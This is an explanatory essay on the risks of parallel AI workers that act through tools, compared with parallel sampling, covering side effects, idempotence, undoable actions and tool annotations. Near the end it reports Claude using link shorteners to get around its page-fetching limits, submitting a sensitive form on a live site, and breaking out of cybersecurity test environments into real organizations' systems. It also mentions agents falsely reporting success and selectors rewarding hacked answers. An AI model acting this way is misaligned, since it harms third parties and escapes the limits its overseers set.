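# Parallel AI workers that act on the world compared with parallel sampling

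## Sampling, delegation and side effects in parallel AI work

A large language model is a program that takes in and produces text. Its operator can run many copies at once, and companies that sell AI systems now set dozens or hundreds of copies to work on a single request to get a faster or better answer. If the copies only produce text, a bad result wastes only the computation used to produce it. But many copies now have tools that let them edit files, run commands, send messages and place orders. People disagree about whether these tools create a new kind of risk in parallel work or only increase the existing risk.

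### From model to worker

A model cannot change a file on its own. It needs a program that runs it in a loop, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop in Claude Code, the company's programming product. The program sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools, and the model answers with text, tool calls, or both. Each tool call is a request, which the program carries out or blocks before returning the result to the model as new text. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

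Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and its tests. On the third turn it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all pass. Finally, it reports that it has fixed the bug.

A *worker* is one running instance of a model that has a task, with or without tools. If the user in this example deletes the worker's final report because they find it unconvincing, the edit to auth.ts remains.

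### Orchestrators and fan-out

An *orchestrator* is the model or program that starts workers, gives them tasks and uses their results. Starting several workers at once is called *fan-out*. In Claude Code, the orchestrator is usually the instance talking with the user. It writes a task message for a new worker, which Anthropic calls a "subagent". The subagent starts with a blank conversation, runs its own loop and returns a summary. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, 20 subagents can run at once by default, and subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers down. There is no cap on the total per session. For bigger jobs, Claude writes a script that acts as the orchestrator. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script can run 16 workers at once by default, or up to 256 if the user raises the limit, with a maximum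 of 1,000 per run.

What parallel workers are allowed to do matters as much as how many there are. Claude Code gives its built-in Explore and Plan workers tools for searching and reading a codebase, but not the tools for writing and editing files. Its general-purpose workers get every tool available to subagents.

OpenAI's rival product, Codex, similarly separates an "explorer" for reading from a "worker" for implementation and fixes. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, Codex defaulted to six open threads and one level of nesting, and started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Codex now also delegates when a project's standing instructions call for it, and the "Ultra" setting in ChatGPT Work allows delegation that nobody requested.

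The largest advertised numbers come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists up to 300 simultaneous subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task. Most of its showcase examples involve searching, downloading and writing, such as looking for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A swarm that size would pose different risks if its members could change a company's live database.

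### Side effects and pure computation

Programmers call a function pure if its output depends only on its inputs and running it changes nothing else. Finding the larger of two numbers is pure, but adding a line to a log file is not, because it changes the file. A program can repeat a pure call, move it earlier or later, or drop it if its result is not needed, without affecting the rest of the program. Repeating the logging call adds an extra line, dropping it leaves a line out, and swapping two such calls changes the order of the lines.

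An AI worker does *pure computation* when its only product is the result it returns, so discarding the result leaves everything else as it was. A *side effect* is any change a worker makes outside its own text that others can observe or that persists after the worker stops. In programming, a pure function must also return the same output every time it gets the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers, but its work still counts as pure here if it has no side effects. The money and electricity a worker uses do not count as side effects.

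Restarting a stalled worker in Claude Code's workflows combines resampling with side effects. When a worker's output stalls for long enough, the system starts it again from the same prompt, without the transcript of the first attempt. Anthropic warns: "Files the stalled attempt already changed stay changed." The second attempt may therefore begin in a folder that the first one partly changed, with no record of those changes in its context.

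Li, Li and colleagues (2026) documented a larger case of the same thing in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. They gave Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming agent, 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes, the orchestrator divided 22 subcommands among 20 workers, which all started within 11 seconds of one another. It then waited for the whole batch, assuming it had two hours. Two workers reported back. The deadline cut off the other 18, but five of them had already written source files to the shared workspace. An orchestrator that relied only on reports would have counted two contributions and missed at least five more, which were in the workspace, unchecked. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

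Tool builders already treat reading and writing differently in parallel work. When a Claude worker requests several tool calls in one turn, Anthropic's software can run the read-only ones at the same time but runs edits and shell commands one after another. It treats a developer's own tools as state-changing unless the developer marks them read-only. OpenAI advises users to try parallel agents on read-heavy work first and to take more care with parallel writing. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) rates parallel reads as relatively safe and warns that parallel writes can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

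### Four combinations

Parallel AI work varies in two independent ways, which discussions of "parallel agents" tend to conflate. The first is whether the workers have the same task. In *sampling*, the orchestrator gives several workers the same task and keeps one result or takes a vote. In *delegation*, it gives them different parts of a job and uses all the results. The second is whether the work has side effects.

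| | Pure computation | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Ten attempts at a proof | Ten workers with the same instruction to book one flight |
| Delegation | Ten read-only researchers | Ten workers editing one codebase |

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives real products as examples for three of the four cells. In xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, several instances attempt the same problem. In Claude Research, instances take different subtasks but have no side effects on a shared environment. In Claude Code, each instance can edit the repository, and its edits may conflict with those of other instances.

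The ten proofs are the easiest case because the orchestrator can keep one that checks out and discard the other nine. The ten researchers are nearly as easy. Delegation uses everybody's work, so a careless researcher can spoil the final report, but an orchestrator that spots the problem can drop that contribution or order a new one. In the codebase, the workers' results are no longer separate, so the orchestrator can't simply keep or discard each one. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that two workers on the same codebase may edit the same file or make incompatible changes.

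Epoch AI has no product for the remaining cell, which is understandable. Sampling makes sense because rejected attempts have no effect on the outside world. If ten workers each book the flight, the orchestrator can keep the best confirmation and delete the other nine, but the airline will still hold ten reservations. Nobody would design a system this way on purpose, but it can happen by accident when a developer applies a method that worked for proofs to workers that hold a payment tool.

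Real systems also combine sampling and delegation. Claude Code's research workflow splits a question into several angles, which is delegation, and then takes a vote on each claim, which is sampling. A worker's column can also change over time. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 workers, each with a separate copy of the files, so their edits are almost as easy to discard as text while they work.

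### The claim and the case against it

The claim examined here is that side effects make the risk of parallel work different in kind. An orchestrator can discard results from workers that only compute before those results affect the world, but when workers act, the effects of every *branch* (one worker's line of attempts) have already happened by the time it chooses among them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) states that "parallel plans execute real tool calls; losing branches leave residual side effects." It also lists two other gaps in current agent software: workers interleave their writes to the same resource, and some effects cannot be undone.

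Research on speculative execution, in which a system runs ahead on a guess and checks it afterwards, draws the same boundary between work that can be discarded and actions that change state. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets a weaker model run ahead as long as it only reads, since a wrong read can be thrown away, and brings in a stronger model before any action that changes state. *SPECMEM* (2026) notes that running a drafted tool call early commits its side effect even if the check then rejects the draft. Both problems can arise with a single worker that runs ahead of its checker, which offers a basis for the opposing view.

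On that view, fan-out is only more computation at answer time. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng presents parallel agents as another way to improve performance, alongside more training data, more training computation and longer reasoning, with the advantage that the user does not wait longer. His examples include research agents that read web pages in parallel and coding agents that work on different parts of one codebase, and he treats them as instances of one trend.

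Ng's argument extends easily to risk, though Ng is not writing about it. A single worker with the same tools could make every tool call in a parallel run, one after another, and end up with the same ten flights. A lone worker can also delete a database. Fan-out by itself does not give workers new powers. Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and Codex's inherit its sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can touch. The danger, then, comes from the tools, and using ten workers instead of one only multiplies it by ten.

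Measurements of performance lend this some support. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with an orchestrator and subagents on tasks that require building a whole program. On randomly drawn tasks, the subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol achieved most of it far more cheaply when its prompt included a one-line instruction to start by trying out the program it had to rebuild. Li and colleagues ran 354 tasks on Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents on and off. Subagents changed the share of tasks fully solved by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points, and raised token use (the amount of text the models processed) to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the single-agent level. These results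 concern performance, so they don't show that one well-instructed worker can also do most of the damage a team can.

That last step is weaker than it looks. Both studies scored the finished program without counting what rejected or abandoned work left behind. Li and colleagues also sorted the failures they saw into four categories, one of which is "shared state and merge", and a worker running alone has no other worker's changes to merge.

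A single worker could book the same flight twice, but it is unlikely to, because it sees the first confirmation before it considers booking again. Ten workers that start together can each check for a booking, find none, and go ahead. This may be a failure of orchestration, since a competent orchestrator would have sent only one worker to book, but parallel sampling never needed that precaution.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

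A fair test has to compare parallel action with both parallel sampling and one worker making the same tool calls in sequence. Compared with parallel sampling alone, parallel action will look worse simply because tools are dangerous. To support the claim that acting in parallel is itself worse, the difference must also appear in the comparison with the single worker.

Adding branches may affect the risk of harm differently in sampling and delegation. With a reliable checker, an eleventh attempt at a proof adds another chance of a correct one and does no damage if it fails. An eleventh worker with a payment card adds another chance of a wrong charge, whatever the orchestrator decides afterwards. If extra branches lower the risk in sampling and raise it in delegation, it is hard to call the difference one of degree, but that view stands if they raise the risk in both, only faster in one.

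Parallel samples don't affect one another, but workers acting on a shared environment can. Removing one of ten independent proof attempts would leave the other nine unchanged, whereas removing one of ten workers editing a codebase might lead the rest to read different files, hit different errors and write different code. A single worker can also run into problems caused by its own earlier edits, but it normally has a record of them in its conversation.

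The orchestrator can discard a bad branch only if the world ends up as it would have been had the branch never run; ignoring the branch's report is not enough. This may be possible for some of a branch's actions but not others. In Mohammadi and colleagues' holiday booking example, the agent can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email.

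A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ten workers that each send a wrong email to a different customer don't interfere with one another, but nobody can take the emails back. When ten workers edit the same codebase, their changes may conflict repeatedly, but a single command can restore an earlier version if the project keeps a full history of its files.

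## Why a discarded sample costs only computation

In parallel sampling, the orchestrator gives N workers the same prompt and collects their answers. It uses a *selector*, such as a vote, a test or another model, to choose one answer, then returns that answer and deletes the rest. If the workers had no side effects, discarding an answer wastes only the computation used to produce it.

### Voting and best-of-N

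*Best-of-N* selection scores every answer and keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied it to grade-school math. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, then drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

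*Majority voting* needs no second model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had a model reason through each problem 40 times and returned the most common final answer. On the same set of math problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with voting. Voting only works if answers can match exactly, so it suits numerical answers better than essays.

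*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a program that still chose its answers by voting, in a competition with 50 olympiad-level math problems and a five-hour limit. The program ran eight attempts per problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and each attempt could run Python code in an enclosed environment (a sandbox). Once four attempts agreed on an answer, the program cancelled the rest. Over 21 runs it averaged 39.3 correct answers, and its best run reached 42. According to the competition's hosts, the same model solves about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 tries. Some of that gap comes from comparing eight attempts with 20, but the vote also rejected correct answers that were less common than a wrong one. A smaller model averaged 31 with eight attempts per problem but scored 26 with 32, because each attempt had less time.

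Longer searches also reach limits. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one agent and four independent agents the same total budget. Using four agents raised the average best score by 21% on a programming contest problem, but brought no gain on a task to improve the training of a small language model. Progress slowed on most tasks as the agents' histories grew, and deleting those histories revived it. On the contest problem, four agents that continued from a plateau gained another 1.9%. When the researchers instead deleted all conversations, kept only the best candidate and restarted from it, the agents gained 7.0% at about half the cost. The researchers could discard the other candidates because these were files in folders that their software controlled, so deleting a candidate also removed all its effects.

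### Success and harm with more branches

Suppose each branch succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the selector always recognizes a correct answer. All N branches fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.3, using ten branches raises the success rate from 30% to about 97%.

Now suppose the branches act, and each has probability q of doing lasting harm, such as charging the wrong card. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the expected number of harms is Nq. The table uses p = 0.3 and q = 0.01.

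| Branches | Chance of success | Chance of any harm if all act | Expected harms if all act | Chance of harm if only the winner acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 26.0% | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63.4% | 1 | 1% |

After ten branches, the chance of success is already close to its maximum, but each further branch still adds 0.01 to the expected number of harms. The eleventh branch raises the chance of success by less than 0.9 percentage points. Whether it is worth running depends on how serious the harm is. For a deleted customer database, the relevant measure is the chance of any harm, while for wrong charges of $20 it is the expected number of harms, because each charge adds another $20 to the loss.

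The last column stays at 1% because only one answer is used. This figure is correct only if the selected answer is as likely to be harmful as any other, which depends on the selector.

A single worker that retries after each failure causes less harm on average than ten workers that start together. With the same p and q, a reliable check after each attempt and a limit of ten attempts, it also succeeds 97% of the time. But it makes only 3.2 attempts on average, so the expected number of harms is 0.03 instead of 0.1. The ten parallel workers finish sooner but cause about three times as much harm on average, because most of their attempts are unnecessary. The difference is one of degree, and it disappears if the single worker makes all ten attempts regardless.

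An orchestrator can also sample several plans and carry out only one. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested this with small models that operate a desktop computer. At each step, a planner wrote up to four candidate plans, a judge chose one, and another model turned it into a click or keystroke. The unused plans had no effect on the computer. On 361 tasks, going from one plan to four raised the success rate, partly because a badly formatted plan no longer stopped the agent if another was readable. But the amount of text the models processed grew faster than the success rate, and the system still did worse than a single model with no separate planner.

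Even here, the agent can cause harm at every step, not just once per task. If it takes 15 steps, it acts 15 times, so the harm formula applies with steps in place of branches. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a method that uses more resources and tries each candidate action in a private copy of the machine before anything happens on the real one.

### Counting one success or all of them

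*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, researchers run the task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses this method because the simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

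*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get it right every time. This measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, estimated from c successes in n runs as C(c, k) / C(n, k). If a worker succeeds in three of ten runs, its pass@2 is 53% and its pass^2 is 7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the paper's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model was reliable on some tasks and much less so on others.

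When sampling involves only computation, pass@k is the right measure, or at least an upper limit that a real selector may not reach. Delegation is closer to pass^k because the job needs every part, but its workers have different tasks, so their separate success rates must be multiplied. If ten workers each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. When several workers act on the same task, pass^k is again closer because every attempt counts, but it is too strict because a failed attempt may have changed nothing. Neither measure gives the chance that all k attempts are harmless, which is (1 − q)^k if each attempt does harm with probability q.

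The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts per model at each of 25 banking tasks. Grok completed 20 tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Claude Opus 17, so Grok ranks first on pass@8 with 80%. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok completed one and Gemini none. The gaps are rough with so few tasks, but an operator who chose Grok for its pass@8 and then let every attempt act would have made a poor choice. Coding agents show a similar gap in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where scores fall by a factor of two to three when all three attempts must succeed instead of at least one.

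In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. They graded each attempt mainly by the state of the database afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% all 20 times. Almost half of its attempts failed. The researchers reset the database before each attempt, because pass@k becomes unreliable if attempts share records or side effects.

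The 89% was therefore measured on 20 separate copies of each company's records. In a live database, a second attempt at a refund would start from whatever the first had changed, and the changes made by failed attempts would remain alongside those made by the successful one. Across the models tested, the agent had changed records and left them in the wrong state in an average of about 10% of failures.

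### When branches share their errors

The formulas assume independent samples, but samples from one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Statisticians account for this with an effective number of samples, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the actual number of samples and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two samples. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 for rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 samples equivalent to about 1.1.

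On any one question, however, the draws in that study scattered almost independently around the model's usual answer. The correlation arose because the usual answer was wrong, which further draws cannot correct. The success formula can therefore be accurate when each question has its own p, as in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), but far off when p is an average across questions. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. With that average, the formula predicts 99.9% success after ten attempts, but the true rate is still 50%.

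Nitarach argues that correlation was not an issue in the math competition, because all 19 correlations calculated from individual problems were negative. The negative values do not support this claim, because the formula simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for any problem with both right and wrong attempts, where N is the number of attempts. It gives −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, whatever the model does.

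If each of N branches has probability q of causing harm, shared errors make it less likely that any harm occurs but leave the expected number of harmful branches at Nq. Suppose 100 branches share a flaw that appears on 1% of tasks. The chance of any harm is then 1%, compared with 63% if the branches erred independently, but when the flaw appears, all 100 branches cause harm. If the branches only produce text, the flaw yields only 100 copies of the same wrong answer, and the orchestrator returns one.

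### Selectors that choose badly

The success formula also assumes a selector that recognizes every correct answer. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this, but a vote often does not. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

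Tests can also accept wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set. However many attempts a model makes, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct, and that share was lower for weaker models. The researchers then assigned a penalty to accepting a faulty program. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

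More samples can also make the result worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, a correct answer usually wins when there are few samples. As the number of samples grows, the highest score is increasingly likely to belong to a wrong answer.

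If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the highest score among wrong answers matches the highest among right answers at roughly exp(d² / 2s²) samples, where d is the difference between the averages and s the difference between the standard deviations. With s = 0.5, that is about seven samples when d = 1 and about 3,000 when d = 2. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2021, when their results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to solutions that fooled the verifier.

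A wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but the purpose of sampling is to choose an answer to use. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of using the chosen sample with a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring movement before choosing again.

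With an accurate simulator, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. Extra branches therefore made the robot safer, whereas they add to the danger when all of them act. When the researchers built errors into the simulator, the rate fell only to 9.1% on average, and in some cases it rose. On one task, which they chose because it showed the effect strongly, violations rose from four runs in ten with five candidates to eight in ten with 50.

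Rejecting every movement that looked unsafe did not solve the problem. In a test with noisy predictions, the number of unsafe choices that got past this filter rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The filter could only remove dangers that the simulator had predicted, and a larger pool contained more high-scoring movements whose dangers the simulator had missed.

The probability that the selected answer is harmful therefore depends heavily on the selector. If the selector picks a harmless answer whenever there is one, the selected answer is harmful only when all N answers are, which has probability q^N. If it picks a harmful answer whenever there is one, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)^N, or 63% for 100 branches with q = 0.01. This is also the probability that at least one branch does harm when all 100 act. A bad enough selector can thus remove much of the protection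 that sampling offers, though sampling still limits the harm to that of one answer, when 100 acting branches could each do harm.

### Stopping the losing branches early

Sampling can save time if the orchestrator accepts the first answer and stops the other workers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, built a system called M1-Parallel that does this with whole teams. Each team has an orchestrator and four specialists that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. Several teams attempt the same question from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require research and tools. Five teams produced answers 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as one team, at 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost and with no loss of accuracy.

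In another mode, M1-Parallel waits for all the teams and has a model combine their answers. With five teams, this mode solved seven more of the 86 medium-difficulty questions than a single team did. A selector that always chose the right answer when any team had found it would have solved more.

Zhang and colleagues define the cost of a run as what all the teams have spent on model calls by the time the first answer arrives. This excludes any changes that losing teams have made to files, accounts or websites. That is reasonable for GAIA, where the teams only have to answer questions. But the teams have a browser and a terminal, so a developer could also give the system tasks that require such changes, like changing a booking.

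Early stopping would then interrupt work in progress. On the easiest questions, the fastest of three teams took 125 seconds on average and the slowest took 301, so the slowest was about two-fifths of the way through when the system stopped it. By then, a team changing a booking might have cancelled the old reservation but not yet made the new one. Nitarach's program could safely cancel attempts halfway because they had only run calculations in a sandbox.

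A command that a worker started in the background can also keep running after the worker is stopped. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), which proposes operating-system support for branching agents, therefore requires that ending a branch reliably ends all its processes and that failed branches leave no side effects.

A team that declares itself finished too soon is also more likely to win a race. Lee and Choi found that giving their agents more steps or a longer history led to fewer stalled runs but more false reports of success. Accuracy did not fall in M1-Parallel's tests, so quick answers were no worse than slow ones on those questions. If the teams were changing bookings, a false report of success would also stop a team that was about to do the job properly.

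## Which tool calls leave a trace

Whether an orchestrator can safely stop or discard a worker depends on what the worker has already done with its tools. Developers usually start by separating reads, such as looking up a booking, from writes, which change something, such as cancelling the booking. They then divide the writes by what happens when a call runs twice and by whether anyone can undo it.

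### Reads, overwrites and additions

An orchestrator can discard the result of a read as easily as it discards text, but some writes change more each time they are repeated. A write is *idempotent* if repeating it has the same effect as making it once. Setting a product's price to $25 is idempotent, because the price ends up at $25 whether the call runs once or ten times. Raising the price by $5 is not, because each call builds on the current value, so ten calls would take a $20 product to $70. The documentation of Nuxt, a framework for building websites, classes updating a record as idempotent, and deleting one too, because a second deletion finds nothing left to delete. Creating a record is not idempotent, because each call adds another.

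An idempotent call is safe to repeat if its reply is lost, but its effect remains when the worker's transcript is discarded. If a worker changes a price from $20 to $25, deleting its transcript doesn't change the price back, and the old price is lost if nobody recorded it. An unwanted new record is often easier to clean up, because whoever deletes it doesn't need to know what was there before.

Idempotence also helps less when several workers have the same task. Ten workers asked to set a fair price for a product may choose ten different prices. Each call is idempotent, but the product keeps the last price written, which may not be the one the orchestrator selected. Even a retry can overwrite another worker's price. If one worker sets $25, another sets $30 and the first then retries, the price goes back to $25.

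### Effects that a system can undo or delay

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to manage the side effects of AI agents. They classify writes by whether a second action can undo the effect and whether the system can delay the call until the orchestrator has chosen a branch. They call the moment when provisional effects become permanent the *commit*. A *compensation* is a second action meant to cancel an earlier one.

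| Class | Example | When the worker makes the call | If the orchestrator discards the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Holding a refundable flight | The call runs at once | Atomix cancels the hold, perhaps for a fee |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change until the commit | Atomix deletes the stored change |
| Irreversible and gated | Sending a confirmation email | Atomix holds the call until the commit | Atomix never sends the email |
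| Idempotent with known outcome | A payment request with an idempotency key | The call runs at once | Atomix treats it as reversible, without a custom compensation |

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the payment service recognize a repeat and charge only once. It prevents duplicate charges when one worker retries a request, but ten workers that each generate their own key can still make ten payments unless the developer derives the key from the workers' shared task.

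In this scheme, the email can't be recalled once sent, but it leaves no trace when the orchestrator discards the branch, because it never went out. Atomix can cancel the flight hold, but the hold can still leave a fee, and other people can see it in the meantime. If ten branches each hold a seat on a flight with ten seats left, another customer will find the flight full, even though nine of the holds disappear a few minutes later. So whether a branch leaves a trace depends as much on when the effect happens as on whether anyone can undo it.

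Delaying an action also causes problems when a worker needs the result to continue. A worker that sends an email through Atomix gets a notice that the message is queued, which is enough for a confirmation at the end of a job. But a worker that has to ask a hotel about late arrival before choosing a room can't get an answer until the commit, and the orchestrator may hold off committing until the worker has chosen.

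An action's class depends partly on whether the software around the tool, which Mohammadi and colleagues call an adapter, can hold the change back. This is why they list file edits as reversible but local file writes as bufferable. The adapter also supplies the class, and Atomix relies on that class being correct. If a developer listed an email tool as reversible, the email would go out at once, and no compensation could recall it.

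### Labels that nothing enforces

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client* is the program that runs the model and carries out the model's tool calls. Since a revision in March 2025, a server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. A post by the MCP project gives their default values (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

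| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads and changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or irreversibly change something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

The defaults are cautious. If a server provides no annotations, the client should assume that the tool can change things, destroy data, do further damage if called again and reach the outside world.

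But the annotations are only hints, as their names indicate. The protocol doesn't check that a tool behaves as its annotations describe, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The software company Stacklok points out in *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* that a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Honest developers can get annotations wrong too. Someone who builds a search tool may mark it as read-only, forgetting that it saves every query to the user's history.

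Even if the labels are correct, an orchestrator cannot tell from them whether it can discard a branch. None of the four labels indicates whether a system can delay the call. The label closest to showing whether a call can be undone is destructiveHint, but developers could reasonably apply it in different ways. IBM's ContextForge documentation describes it as a warning of irreversible changes, which would cover an email tool. Nuxt's example marks a tool that creates records as non-destructive, and a developer who followed it might label an email tool the same way, since sending an email also adds something and deletes nothing. Nuxt also marks its update tool as non-destructive, though an update can replace the only copy of a value. If an operator let ten branches use every "non-destructive" tool, the branches could send ten emails and overwrite the only record of a price.

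Six separate proposals would change the Model Context Protocol's tool annotations, according to the charter of one of the protocol's interest groups. The group is also considering annotations that a server would supply at run time or attach to a tool's response. These could help with tools whose effects vary from call to call, since a fixed annotation has to cover every use.

### How Claude Code's software uses the distinction

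Claude Code lets read-only calls overlap but runs edits and shell commands one at a time. For outside tools, it relies on the MCP label to identify read-only calls. The Agent SDK, a kit for building applications on Claude Code's loop, also relies on this label, and Anthropic tells developers to set readOnlyHint if they want their own tool to run in parallel. Nothing enforces the label, so a tool wrongly marked read-only could let two writes collide.

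The rule covers the calls that one worker makes in one turn, so it doesn't order the edits of two subagents. It also doesn't make a branch easier to discard, because ten edits made one after another stay in the files just as ten simultaneous edits would.

Putting the three tools for reading and searching on the SDK's list of allowed tools lets a worker use them without asking, but the other tools remain available, subject to permission. To keep the worker from writing in the first place, the developer has to put those other tools on a second list, which blocks them whatever the other settings are.

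OpenHands, an open-source platform for programming agents, publishes sample code that relies only on instructions to keep its subagents read-only. An orchestrator sends three subagents to analyze a project's structure, documentation and dependencies. Each subagent can run up to four tool calls at once, so up to twelve can run in parallel. The job consists of reading and counting, so if the subagents follow their instructions, nothing changes until the orchestrator writes the final report. But each subagent has a terminal and a file editor, which it could use to change any file it can reach.

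### Calls that are hard to classify

Shell commands are the most common hard case. In Anthropic's auth.ts example, the worker's test command, "npm test", runs whatever the project's developers put in the test script. The command looks the same whether the script only does calculations or creates fifty accounts in a database.

A cautious system can assume the worst about what a tool call will do. Anthropic's scheduling rule treats every shell command as a write, so even a command that lists the files in a folder has to wait its turn. Atomix's adapters register everything a call might touch, then narrow the list once the result shows what it did touch. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that too broad a guess makes other workers wait, while too narrow a guess lets conflicting changes through. This caution helps with scheduling but is less useful for discarding a branch, because cleaning up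 after a command requires knowing what it actually did.

Web requests are hard to classify because even fetching a page sends information to whoever runs the site. If a worker searches for a patient's name together with a diagnosis, the search company may log both, and deleting the worker's answer does not delete those logs. Opening a link can also trigger an action on some sites, such as confirming a subscription.

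Tool calls that only read can also do harm when many run at once. If the 300 subagents in Moonshot AI's largest advertised swarm each fetched one page per second from the same small site, the site might stop working for everyone else. A single worker fetching the same pages one after another would probably cause no trouble.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of unwanted web activity. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a live website when it should not have, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company found minimal real-world impact. A link-shortening service normally stores each link it creates, so even a worker that has only a page-fetching tool can leave a record on someone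 else's server.

A read leaves no trace, but it can still lead to errors when other workers are acting at the same time. If one worker checks that a seat is free and another then takes it, the first worker holds a *stale read*, a value it still relies on after the value has changed. A booking based on that read may be wrong. Atomix therefore records what a branch has read as well as what it has changed.

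### Evaluation runs that reached real systems

AI companies rely on sampling when they test their models, and they no longer need the output once they have scored the attempts. In cybersecurity tests, each worker has powerful tools and is told to break into a fictional target. Discarding such a run is harmless only if the worker could not reach anything real.

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, of the 141,006 runs reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, six gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. According to the prompts, there was no internet access. Claude had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside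 partner whose test environments Anthropic used, and neither company had noticed.

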